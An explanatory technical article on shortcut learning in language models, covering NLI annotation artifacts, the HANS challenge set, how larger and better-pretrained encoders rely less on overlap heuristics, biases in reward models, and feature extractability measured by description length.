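# How stronger pretrained models change shortcut reliance and the value of debiasing, from language inference to reward models

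## What are shortcuts, and why might a better pretrained model need less debiasing?

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right label in a model's training data but not in general. A model that relies on one can score well on a standard benchmark but fail when the feature no longer predicts the answer, which is close to the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). In language processing, much of the work on shortcuts concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI). Researchers catalogued the shortcuts in NLI and then developed debiasing methods, which are changes to the data, loss or representation meant to stop a model from using a shortcut. Meanwhile, models improved for other reasons, so it became unclear how much debiasing a strong model still needs. The same question now applies to reward models, which score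 the outputs of language models during training.

### Natural language inference and the habits of crowdworkers

An NLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

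The usual training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 392,702 training pairs. The premises come from existing text and speech, including government reports, phone calls, travel guides and fiction. A group of 387 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, three for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. An earlier corpus, Stanford NLI (SNLI), used much the same procedure on image captions.

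People who have to write hundreds of such sentences fall into routines, and the quickest way to make a sentence false is to add "not." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs of several such routines. "Nobody," "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and added reasons or purposes pointed to neutral. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI also tended to be longer, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the rest. The pair about the dogs comes from SNLI's own instructions to its workers and already contains "animals," "outdoors" and a purpose clause, so the instructions may have caused some of these habits.

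Regularities of this kind are dataset artifacts. They come from how people collected the data, and a model can learn them as shortcuts. To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not be doing inference, yet it labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The best full NLI model they tested scored 87.6% on the MNLI examples that this classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong (both figures are for genres that also appear in the training set).

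Artifacts are hard to remove from a finished dataset because each example containing one is correct on its own. The problem is how often a word appears with each label. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no," for example, would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Human workers aren't the only source of artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers without access to the premise also do well on NLI data written by language models.

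### HANS: when overlap gives the wrong answer

Some shortcuts involve both sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned this regularity instead of inference, so they built a challenge set (a test on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers) called HANS.

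Here is a typical pair. The premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that goes by overlap answers *entailment*. But the money went the other way. HANS targets three versions of this mistake:

| Heuristic | What the model takes to be entailed | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
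|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

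The heuristics are nested, since a constituent is a kind of subsequence and a subsequence is a kind of overlap. The last column shows why a model would learn them. There are few counterexamples, which are training pairs where the heuristic predicts the wrong label, and even the count of 261 overstates how much they discourage the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"), so a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

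HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Half are true entailments, and the test merges *neutral* and *contradiction* into one label, so chance is 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. On the entailment half of HANS all four scored 93% or more, as a model that always answers *entailment* would. The other half is the informative one:

| Model | MNLI test accuracy | HANS non-entailment: lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
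|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses parse trees) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored highest of the models tested but was still far below chance. It got half of the "unless the senators ran" cases right and none of the pairs built like the doctor and the actor. The test is reasonable for people, since crowdworkers averaged 76%, with nearly equal accuracy on both halves, and linguists averaged 97%.

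BERT did better than the other three models, but it differed from them in two ways. It had a new architecture, and it had trained on a huge amount of raw text before training on MNLI, whereas the others had trained on MNLI alone. McCoy and colleagues said they could not rule out the extra data as the cause of BERT's better performance.

They were more confident about why BERT failed. Other work had shown that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, so it very likely had the information about who did what to whom, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information. When they added about 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT reached 100% on every part of HANS. But if the added data contained only passives with the label *non-entailment*, BERT swapped one shortcut for another and rejected every passive that was a true entailment.

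### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the backbone

BERT's training on raw text, which needs no human labels, is called pretraining. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

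Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer, which turns the network's summary of the sentence pair into scores for the three labels, and then adjusted all the weights together. In the smaller version of BERT, the summary is 768 numbers long, so the new layer has 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights. The network beneath it, called the backbone of the classifier, has about 110 million weights, all set by pretraining before fine-tuning on MNLI begins.

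*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture, apart from a larger vocabulary, but changed the pretraining. It used over 160GB of text instead of BERT's 16GB, trained for longer with much larger batches, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and masked different words each time a text was repeated. Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with a fine-tuned RoBERTa therefore holds architecture nearly constant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because training time and batch size also changed.

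*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison on HANS and found that RoBERTa did better than BERT. It also included a control that McCoy and colleagues lacked, a BERT network that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. That network scored 49.9% overall, which is chance, so BERT's architecture alone did not help on HANS.

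### How a reward model is made

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers use it to train a language model towards high-scoring responses, or to pick the best of several candidates. The standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a small linear layer, the "head," to a language model. The head converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one score, *r*. OpenAI used this design for the reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, replacing the layer that predicts words in GPT-3 networks with a projection to a single value. A reward model built this way has the same structure as the NLI classifier, but with one output instead of three.

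The training data are preference pairs. For a prompt *x*, a person or an AI judge has compared two responses and chosen one, *y*<sub>c</sub>, over the other, *y*<sub>r</sub>. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the chosen response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

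Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training on the pair would change the weights much more. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.20.

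This loss does not include the judge's reasons. In a dataset where the longer response wins 70% of the time, a reward model that used only length could cut its average loss from 0.69 (the value when all scores are equal) to 0.61 by scoring the longer response about 0.85 higher. Length would then be a shortcut, like word overlap in MNLI, and the other 30% of pairs would be the counterexamples.

### Two places a bias can come from

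A preference for length learned this way comes from the fine-tuning data. A reward model may also have an inherited bias, a preference that comes from its backbone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one with Google's Gemma as its backbone and the other with Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model variants of "Freedom." The preference data cannot explain this difference, because both models were trained on it.

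In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the same kind of swap systematically, but with instruction-following language models instead of reward models. They fine-tuned two backbones on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. Models that shared a backbone had more similar bias patterns than models that shared fine-tuning data.

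Why would fine-tuning leave a bias in place? Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, answer with a linear classifier that has weights *w* from earlier training. Fine-tuning it on an example *x*<sub>i</sub> with label *y*<sub>i</sub> moves the weights along the gradient

$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

which is always a multiple of *x*<sub>i</sub> itself. If some direction in the input space is orthogonal to every fine-tuning example, no update ever touches the weight along it, and whatever the classifier learned there earlier survives unchanged. A reward model is messier than this. It is not linear, its head is new, and so the inheritance has to travel through the backbone's representations. Still, Salman and colleagues saw the effect in real image networks. They planted a yellow square in some of the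 dog pictures used for pretraining, and the square went on causing errors after fine-tuning on other tasks whose images had no such square.

These mechanisms suggest that better pretraining affects the two kinds of bias differently. A shortcut from the fine-tuning data competes with the real rule to reduce the same training loss. If the backbone already represents subjects and objects well, a few hundred counterexamples may be enough for the network to learn that overlap is the worse predictor. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models lost most of their advantage on HANS when such counterexamples were removed. An inherited bias faces no such competition unless the fine-tuning data happen to bear on it. Pretraining doesn't remove it either, because a network that predicts text well also reproduces the biases in that text. These biases might even be stronger in more capable backbones.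 Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma models of many sizes and found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened as the models grew. However, size is only a rough proxy for better pretraining, and they made this comparison on the language models before any reward training.

Fine-tuning can remove biases inherited from pretraining. Salman and colleagues removed the yellow-square bias by spreading the square evenly across the fine-tuning classes, but only when they let every layer of the network change. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also corrected inherited biases with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set. Both methods require knowing which bias to look for.

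The two origins are hard to tell apart in a finished reward model, because a preference for long or confident answers looks the same either way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy in five current reward models. Three of the five share a training pipeline but have different backbones, and tracing a bias to its source requires this kind of comparison.

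## Did larger and better-pretrained encoders rely less on NLI heuristics?

They did, within limits. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups fine-tuned encoders (networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier) on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Above a certain size, stronger encoders relied on the overlap heuristics less often. But even the best got many of the trick pairs wrong, and most of the improvement disappeared on a similar test for paraphrases. These results are historical, since the largest encoder in the main comparisons has about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

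### Two comparisons on HANS

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each backbone for 20 epochs, or passes over the training data, and kept the version that did best on ordinary validation examples. They averaged five runs with different random seeds, which set choices such as the order of the examples. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, covered a wider range of model sizes. They trained each model first with Hugging Face's code library, then again with their own code. In the table, the "20 epochs" columns come from Tu and the others from Bhargava. All scores are percentages.

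| Backbone | Parameters | MNLI, 20 epochs | HANS, 20 epochs | MNLI, library code | HANS, library code | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4M | – | – | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11M | – | – | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29M | – | – | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42M | – | – | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 110M | 67.9 | 49.9 | – | – | – |
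| BERT-base | 110M | 84.5 | 62.5 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 86.2 | 71.4 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.4 | 74.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 89.1 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | – | – | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | – | – | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

The four smallest BERTs did hardly better than chance on HANS. Between BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rose by 15 points while HANS accuracy barely changed. But between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, MNLI accuracy in the 20-epoch runs rose by less than 5 points and HANS accuracy by almost 15. MNLI accuracy was therefore a poor measure of how much a model relied on overlap.

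In a third comparison, *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained models on SNLI and MNLI together, with ten seeds per model. HANS scores averaged 62.3% for BERT-base, 72.4% for BERT-large, 72.5% for RoBERTa-base and 75.9% for RoBERTa-large, all within two points of Tu's. XLNet, an encoder with a different pretraining task, went from 66.3% in its base version to 75.8% in its large one.

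If RoBERTa-large's 80% accuracy included nearly all the true entailments, which were half the examples, it must have got only about 60% of the non-entailments right. The crowdworkers' overall accuracy was lower, at 76%, but nearly even across the two halves.

Accuracy also varied by heuristic, which the overall score doesn't show. In Tu's runs, BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9% on the same parts. On subsequence pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced," BERT-base was close to chance and RoBERTa-base was not far above it.

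### Which change made the difference?

The models in the table differ in several ways, so the cleanest test of size is to compare BERT-base with BERT-large, which share their pretraining text. BERT-large scored 9 points higher on HANS with either Tu's setup or Bhargava's own code, and 18 points higher with the library code. But the number of stored parameters can't explain the differences between models, because ALBERT-base scored 67% and BERT-mini 51% with about the same number. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, so ALBERT-base stores few parameters but is as deep as BERT-base.

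Comparing RoBERTa-base with BERT-base tests the effect of pretraining, since the two models are nearly the same size. RoBERTa-base scored 9 to 19 points higher, depending on the setup, and did about as well as BERT-large with roughly a third of the parameters. Tu and colleagues attributed this to more pretraining text, but RoBERTa also trained for longer.

Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, give a reason to take the second difference seriously. They pretrained a network of BERT-base's depth and width on the British National Corpus, which has about a thirtieth as many words as BERT's text. They kept the total amount of training the same, so the network saw each passage about a thousand times. It scored 64.4% on HANS, against 61.8% for the original BERT-base in the same evaluation. The new network also had an improved architecture, so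 this doesn't prove that the amount of text is irrelevant. However, they then varied the length of pretraining and kept the architecture and the text fixed:

| Pretraining steps | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 58.6% |
| One half | 62.4% |
| Full | 64.4% |
| Double | 65.3% |

Adding BERT's second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, lowered the score to 60.5%. RoBERTa dropped that task and processed about 16 times as many training samples as BERT, so either change could account for part of its lead. There is also evidence that the amount of text matters. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa begins to favour linguistic features over surface ones somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text, far more than the British National Corpus contains.

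The length of fine-tuning also matters. In Tu's runs with BERT-base, MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Three epochs still remained a common choice. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used three to match earlier work, but noted that more than ten would significantly improve HANS scores.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, separated this effect from model size. They tested each backbone after one epoch and after six, on the lexical overlap part of HANS only, and reported the median of six runs:

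| Backbone | Entailment pairs, 1 epoch | Non-entailment pairs, 1 epoch | Entailment pairs, 6 epochs | Non-entailment pairs, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Longer fine-tuning helped RoBERTa-base a lot, but RoBERTa-large needed little of it. On the non-entailment pairs, RoBERTa-large did better after one epoch than BERT-large did after six.

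Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic as the accuracy gap between the two halves. For BERT-base, that gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but average accuracy over the two halves rose only from about 50% to about 53%. The gap shrank mostly because BERT-base answered *entailment* less often. Unlike the RoBERTa models, it did not get much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

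Longer fine-tuning didn't help on every task. Bandel and colleagues also built a reading-comprehension test in which unanswerable questions share many words with the passage. After one epoch, ELECTRA-base, from another family of encoders, got 54% of these questions right, and ELECTRA-large got 71%. Five more epochs added about one point to each.

Finally, the training code affected scores. BERT-base scored 54.0% with the library code and 69.0% with Bhargava's own code, with the same architecture and data and similar learning rates. That 15-point gap is larger than the one between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base in Tu's runs. Bhargava and colleagues found that published scores for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%.

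The choice of code mattered much less for other models, changing scores by at most 2 points for the smallest BERTs, 6 for BERT-large, 5 for RoBERTa-base and 2 for RoBERTa-large. BERT-base seems to be near the threshold where small changes in training determine whether it learns more than the heuristic. The broad ranking is the same with either code, but a precise HANS score for BERT-base means little without the details of its training.

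### One model, a hundred runs

Even identical code can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples changed. On MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs where a heuristic gives the wrong answer, they scored as follows:

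| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

One run could get two thirds of the swapped pairs right ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor") while another got none. Every run failed on passives like "The doctor was paid by the actor". If only one run had been reported, the conclusion about swapped pairs would have depended heavily on which run it was, but the conclusion about passives would have been the same.

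Zhou and colleagues traced much of this instability to the test itself. Let *c*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if a model gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* examples, the variance of accuracy between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

The second sum is large when many examples switch between right and wrong together. This happens on HANS because its pairs come from templates, with 1,000 examples for each of 30 types. Getting one whole type right instead of wrong raises a run's overall score by 3.3 points. MNLI examples are more varied, so their errors largely cancel out.

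*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) took the five best and five worst of McCoy's runs on lexical overlap and tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between two of them. Networks between two heuristic models worked well, but those between a heuristic model and a generalising one worked poorly. This suggests that the runs had learned different strategies, not just more and less accurate versions of the same one.

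Seed variation probably doesn't explain the advantage of stronger backbones. In Zhou's experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.5 points for BERT-base and 1.0 for RoBERTa-base, while their averages were 10 points apart. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base, however, scored too close to rank.

These comparisons use only one pretrained copy of each model, but the pretraining seed can also affect the results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds. Two fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run made the same prediction for 88% of the HANS pairs that go against the heuristics, compared with 82% for two models from different runs. As Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge, the released RoBERTa might simply be a better instance than the released BERT.

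### The exception: paraphrases

Better encoders did not help on every test of word overlap. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 364,000 training pairs of questions from Quora, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Two questions made of the same words usually do, so a model can learn overlap as a shortcut here too. The challenge set PAWS-QQP has 677 pairs that test for this shortcut, such as "Can a bad person become good?" / "Can a good person become bad?" About 28% of them are true paraphrases, so always answering *paraphrase* scores 28% and always answering *not a paraphrase* scores 72%.

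Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same backbones on QQP. On PAWS-QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. The BERT network without pretraining scored 40.6%, higher than pretrained BERT-base, although it was almost 8 points worse on ordinary QQP pairs. RoBERTa-large's scores varied a lot between runs, so its lower score than RoBERTa-base may be noise. All the backbones scored far below the 72% that a model would get by giving the same answer for every pair.

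Bandel and colleagues found the same contrast within a single backbone, RoBERTa-large. After six epochs on MNLI, it correctly classified 92.4% of the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap part of HANS. After six epochs on QQP, it recognised 94.8% of the true paraphrases in PAWS-QQP but only 23.9% of the false ones. Their best model on PAWS-QQP, ELECTRA-large, reached 56.6% overall. A backbone can thus nearly stop using overlap for one task but still rely on it heavily for another. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the counterexamples in QQP, which are fewer and harder to learn from.

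### Leaning towards entailment when unsure

On NLI too, a model could score well on HANS and still have the bias. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI for four epochs and picked out the "hard" training examples, those where the model gave the correct label a low probability throughout training. They then corrupted these examples by inserting random characters into 30% of the content words. In other versions, they substituted, swapped or deleted characters. People could still more or less read the corrupted text.

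Random damage should push predictions in random directions. It also breaks exact word matches between premise and hypothesis, so a model that relied on overlap might be expected to answer *entailment* less often. The opposite happened. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Corruption | BERT, entailment | BERT, contradiction | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, contradiction |
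|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | +18.2 | −28.9 | +11.9 | −8.4 |
| Substitute | +35.5 | −23.9 | +20.4 | −17.6 |
| Swap | +23.8 | −15.5 | +18.1 | −13.9 |
| Delete | +31.7 | −10.3 | +18.4 | −16.3 |

Both models' predictions shifted towards *entailment*, RoBERTa's less than BERT's in most cases. Label frequency can't explain this, because MNLI has as many contradictions as entailments. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models learn to recognise non-entailment slowly and from little evidence, so corruption destroys that ability first. Some word overlap survives the corruption, and the models then rely on it.

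This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't vary overlap separately from the damage, so it gives clearer evidence of a lean towards entailment than of its cause. The experiment also leaves out RoBERTa-large, which has the best HANS scores.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested reliance on individual shortcuts more directly. A language model proposed surface patterns, and the researchers kept those that predicted a label in MNLI. Another model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. If a classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly, the researchers counted it as using that pattern. BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base used six. BERT-base used patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa-base did not.

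## Why does better pretraining reduce some shortcuts and not others?

A shortcut and the real rule agree on most training examples. A model can come to prefer the rule only if it learns from the few examples where they disagree, or if pretraining already gave it that preference. Better pretraining helps in both ways, but only up to a point. Some rules are so much harder to learn than the shortcut that a few hundred counterexamples aren't enough, and in some experiments pretraining barely changed how much a model relied on a shortcut.

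### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably with a stricter matching rule. Even the larger count is less than 0.2% of the training set, so pairs like those in HANS are rare in training but not absent. Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models do well on HANS because they learn from these rare cases, rather than because pretraining prepares them for patterns they have never seen.

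To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and, before fine-tuning, deleted more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell for every backbone. When the deletions reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were near chance, no better than networks without pretraining. Deleting the same number of random examples did no harm. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

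Removing 6.4% of the training set deleted about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the 727 with complete overlap, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap. The deletions also raised the share of entailments from 33% to about 36%, which random deletions would not do, but such a small shift is unlikely to explain a fall to chance.

The same account explains why HANS accuracy keeps rising long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. While fine-tuning BERT-base, Tu and colleagues tracked the counterexamples to the shortcut, non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. Accuracy on such pairs in the validation data also rose, levelling off around epoch 10 compared with epoch 5 for all pairs, so the model wasn't just memorising the counterexamples. A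 likely reason for the delay is that each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the model's error on it. Ordinary examples dominate at first, and the counterexamples matter more once the model has fitted the rest. Stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levels off, which is common practice, therefore ends training while the model is still learning from the counterexamples.

Stronger backbones helped so little on paraphrases because QQP has few counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from than those for language inference. Only 247 of its training pairs, or about 0.07%, use the same words and differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 pairs from PAWS-QQP and, separately, on the same number from HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, while accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose slowly and only got to around 90% with all the data.

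PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and their parse trees are taller (11.4 levels against 7.5). One question in PAWS-QQP is "What's classy if you're rich, but trashy if you're poor?", and the paired question swaps "rich" and "poor." BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did worse on PAWS-QQP as length and tree height increased. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because HANS is built from a few templates, and a model trained on those templates can do well on it without learning much about syntax in general.

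### How easily a model can extract a feature

Sentence length and tree height are rough measures of difficulty. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more general one. It started from a puzzle raised by McCoy and colleagues. BERT seems to have the information about who did what to whom, because a simple classifier can recover it with over 90% accuracy, but BERT often doesn't use it after fine-tuning on MNLI. The paper's explanation is that a model tends to use an imperfect feature that is easy to extract instead of a perfect one that is hard to extract, unless the training data contain enough evidence against the easy one.

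They call the real rule the target feature, *t*, and the shortcut the spurious feature, *s*. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples that have *s* but not *t*:

$$\text{s-only rate} = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a feature when both sides already have the inputs. The sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first block's labels at full cost. Both sides then train a classifier on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues. With *n*<sub>1</sub> labels in the first block, *K* possible labels and *m* blocks, the total is

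$$\text{MDL} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{\text{block } i+1} \mid x_{\text{block } i+1}\big)$$

where *p*<sub>θi</sub> is the classifier trained on the first *i* blocks. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples costs few bits. Final accuracy would miss this, since two features can both reach 99% while one takes far more data to get there.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences with yes/no labels, and the first block of 100 labels takes 100 bits. For an easy feature such as "contains the word *not*," the classifier might then give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the other 900 sentences. Each label takes −log<sub>2</sub> 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits, so the total is about 113 bits. For a harder feature such as "the verb agrees with its subject," the classifier might give the correct label a probability of only 0.6 on each of the next 400 sentences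 (295 bits) and, after retraining, 0.9 on each of the last 500 (76 bits), for a total of 471 bits. If the easy feature is the shortcut and the hard one is the rule, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) is 113/471 ≈ 0.24. The lower this ratio, the more counterexamples the model should need.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the prediction on a small network without pretraining. It classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. They varied the rule:

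| Rule that determines the label | MDL of the rule (thousands of bits) | MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the rule was "contains a 1," the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut. It kept failing when the rule was that the first and last numbers were equal, even when a large portion of the examples contradicted the shortcut. Encoding the labels for the last two rules took more than the 200,000 bits needed to send them uncompressed, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes. The order of difficulty is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

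They then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 datasets that each paired one grammatical rule with one shortcut. In one, the rule is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" satisfies both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but keeps the shortcut, which makes the sentence a counterexample. For each dataset, they found the lowest s-only rate at which the model reached an F-score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.99. The rank correlation between that rate and the MDL ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut,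 the models learned it without any counterexamples.

These are correlations over 20 artificial datasets, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability is the cause. Their results also explain differences between features better than differences between pretrained models, since RoBERTa performed about as well as BERT here, unlike on HANS.

Still, similar patterns appear elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work on images by Hermann and Lampinen, in which networks typically favoured whichever of two equally predictive features a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies description length to the learned model as a whole. It argues that a more complex rule is worth learning only if it saves more bits in describing the labels than the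 rule takes to describe, so the feature a model uses depends on how much data it has. The theory correctly predicted how models behaved on partly synthetic datasets when the shortcut stopped working.

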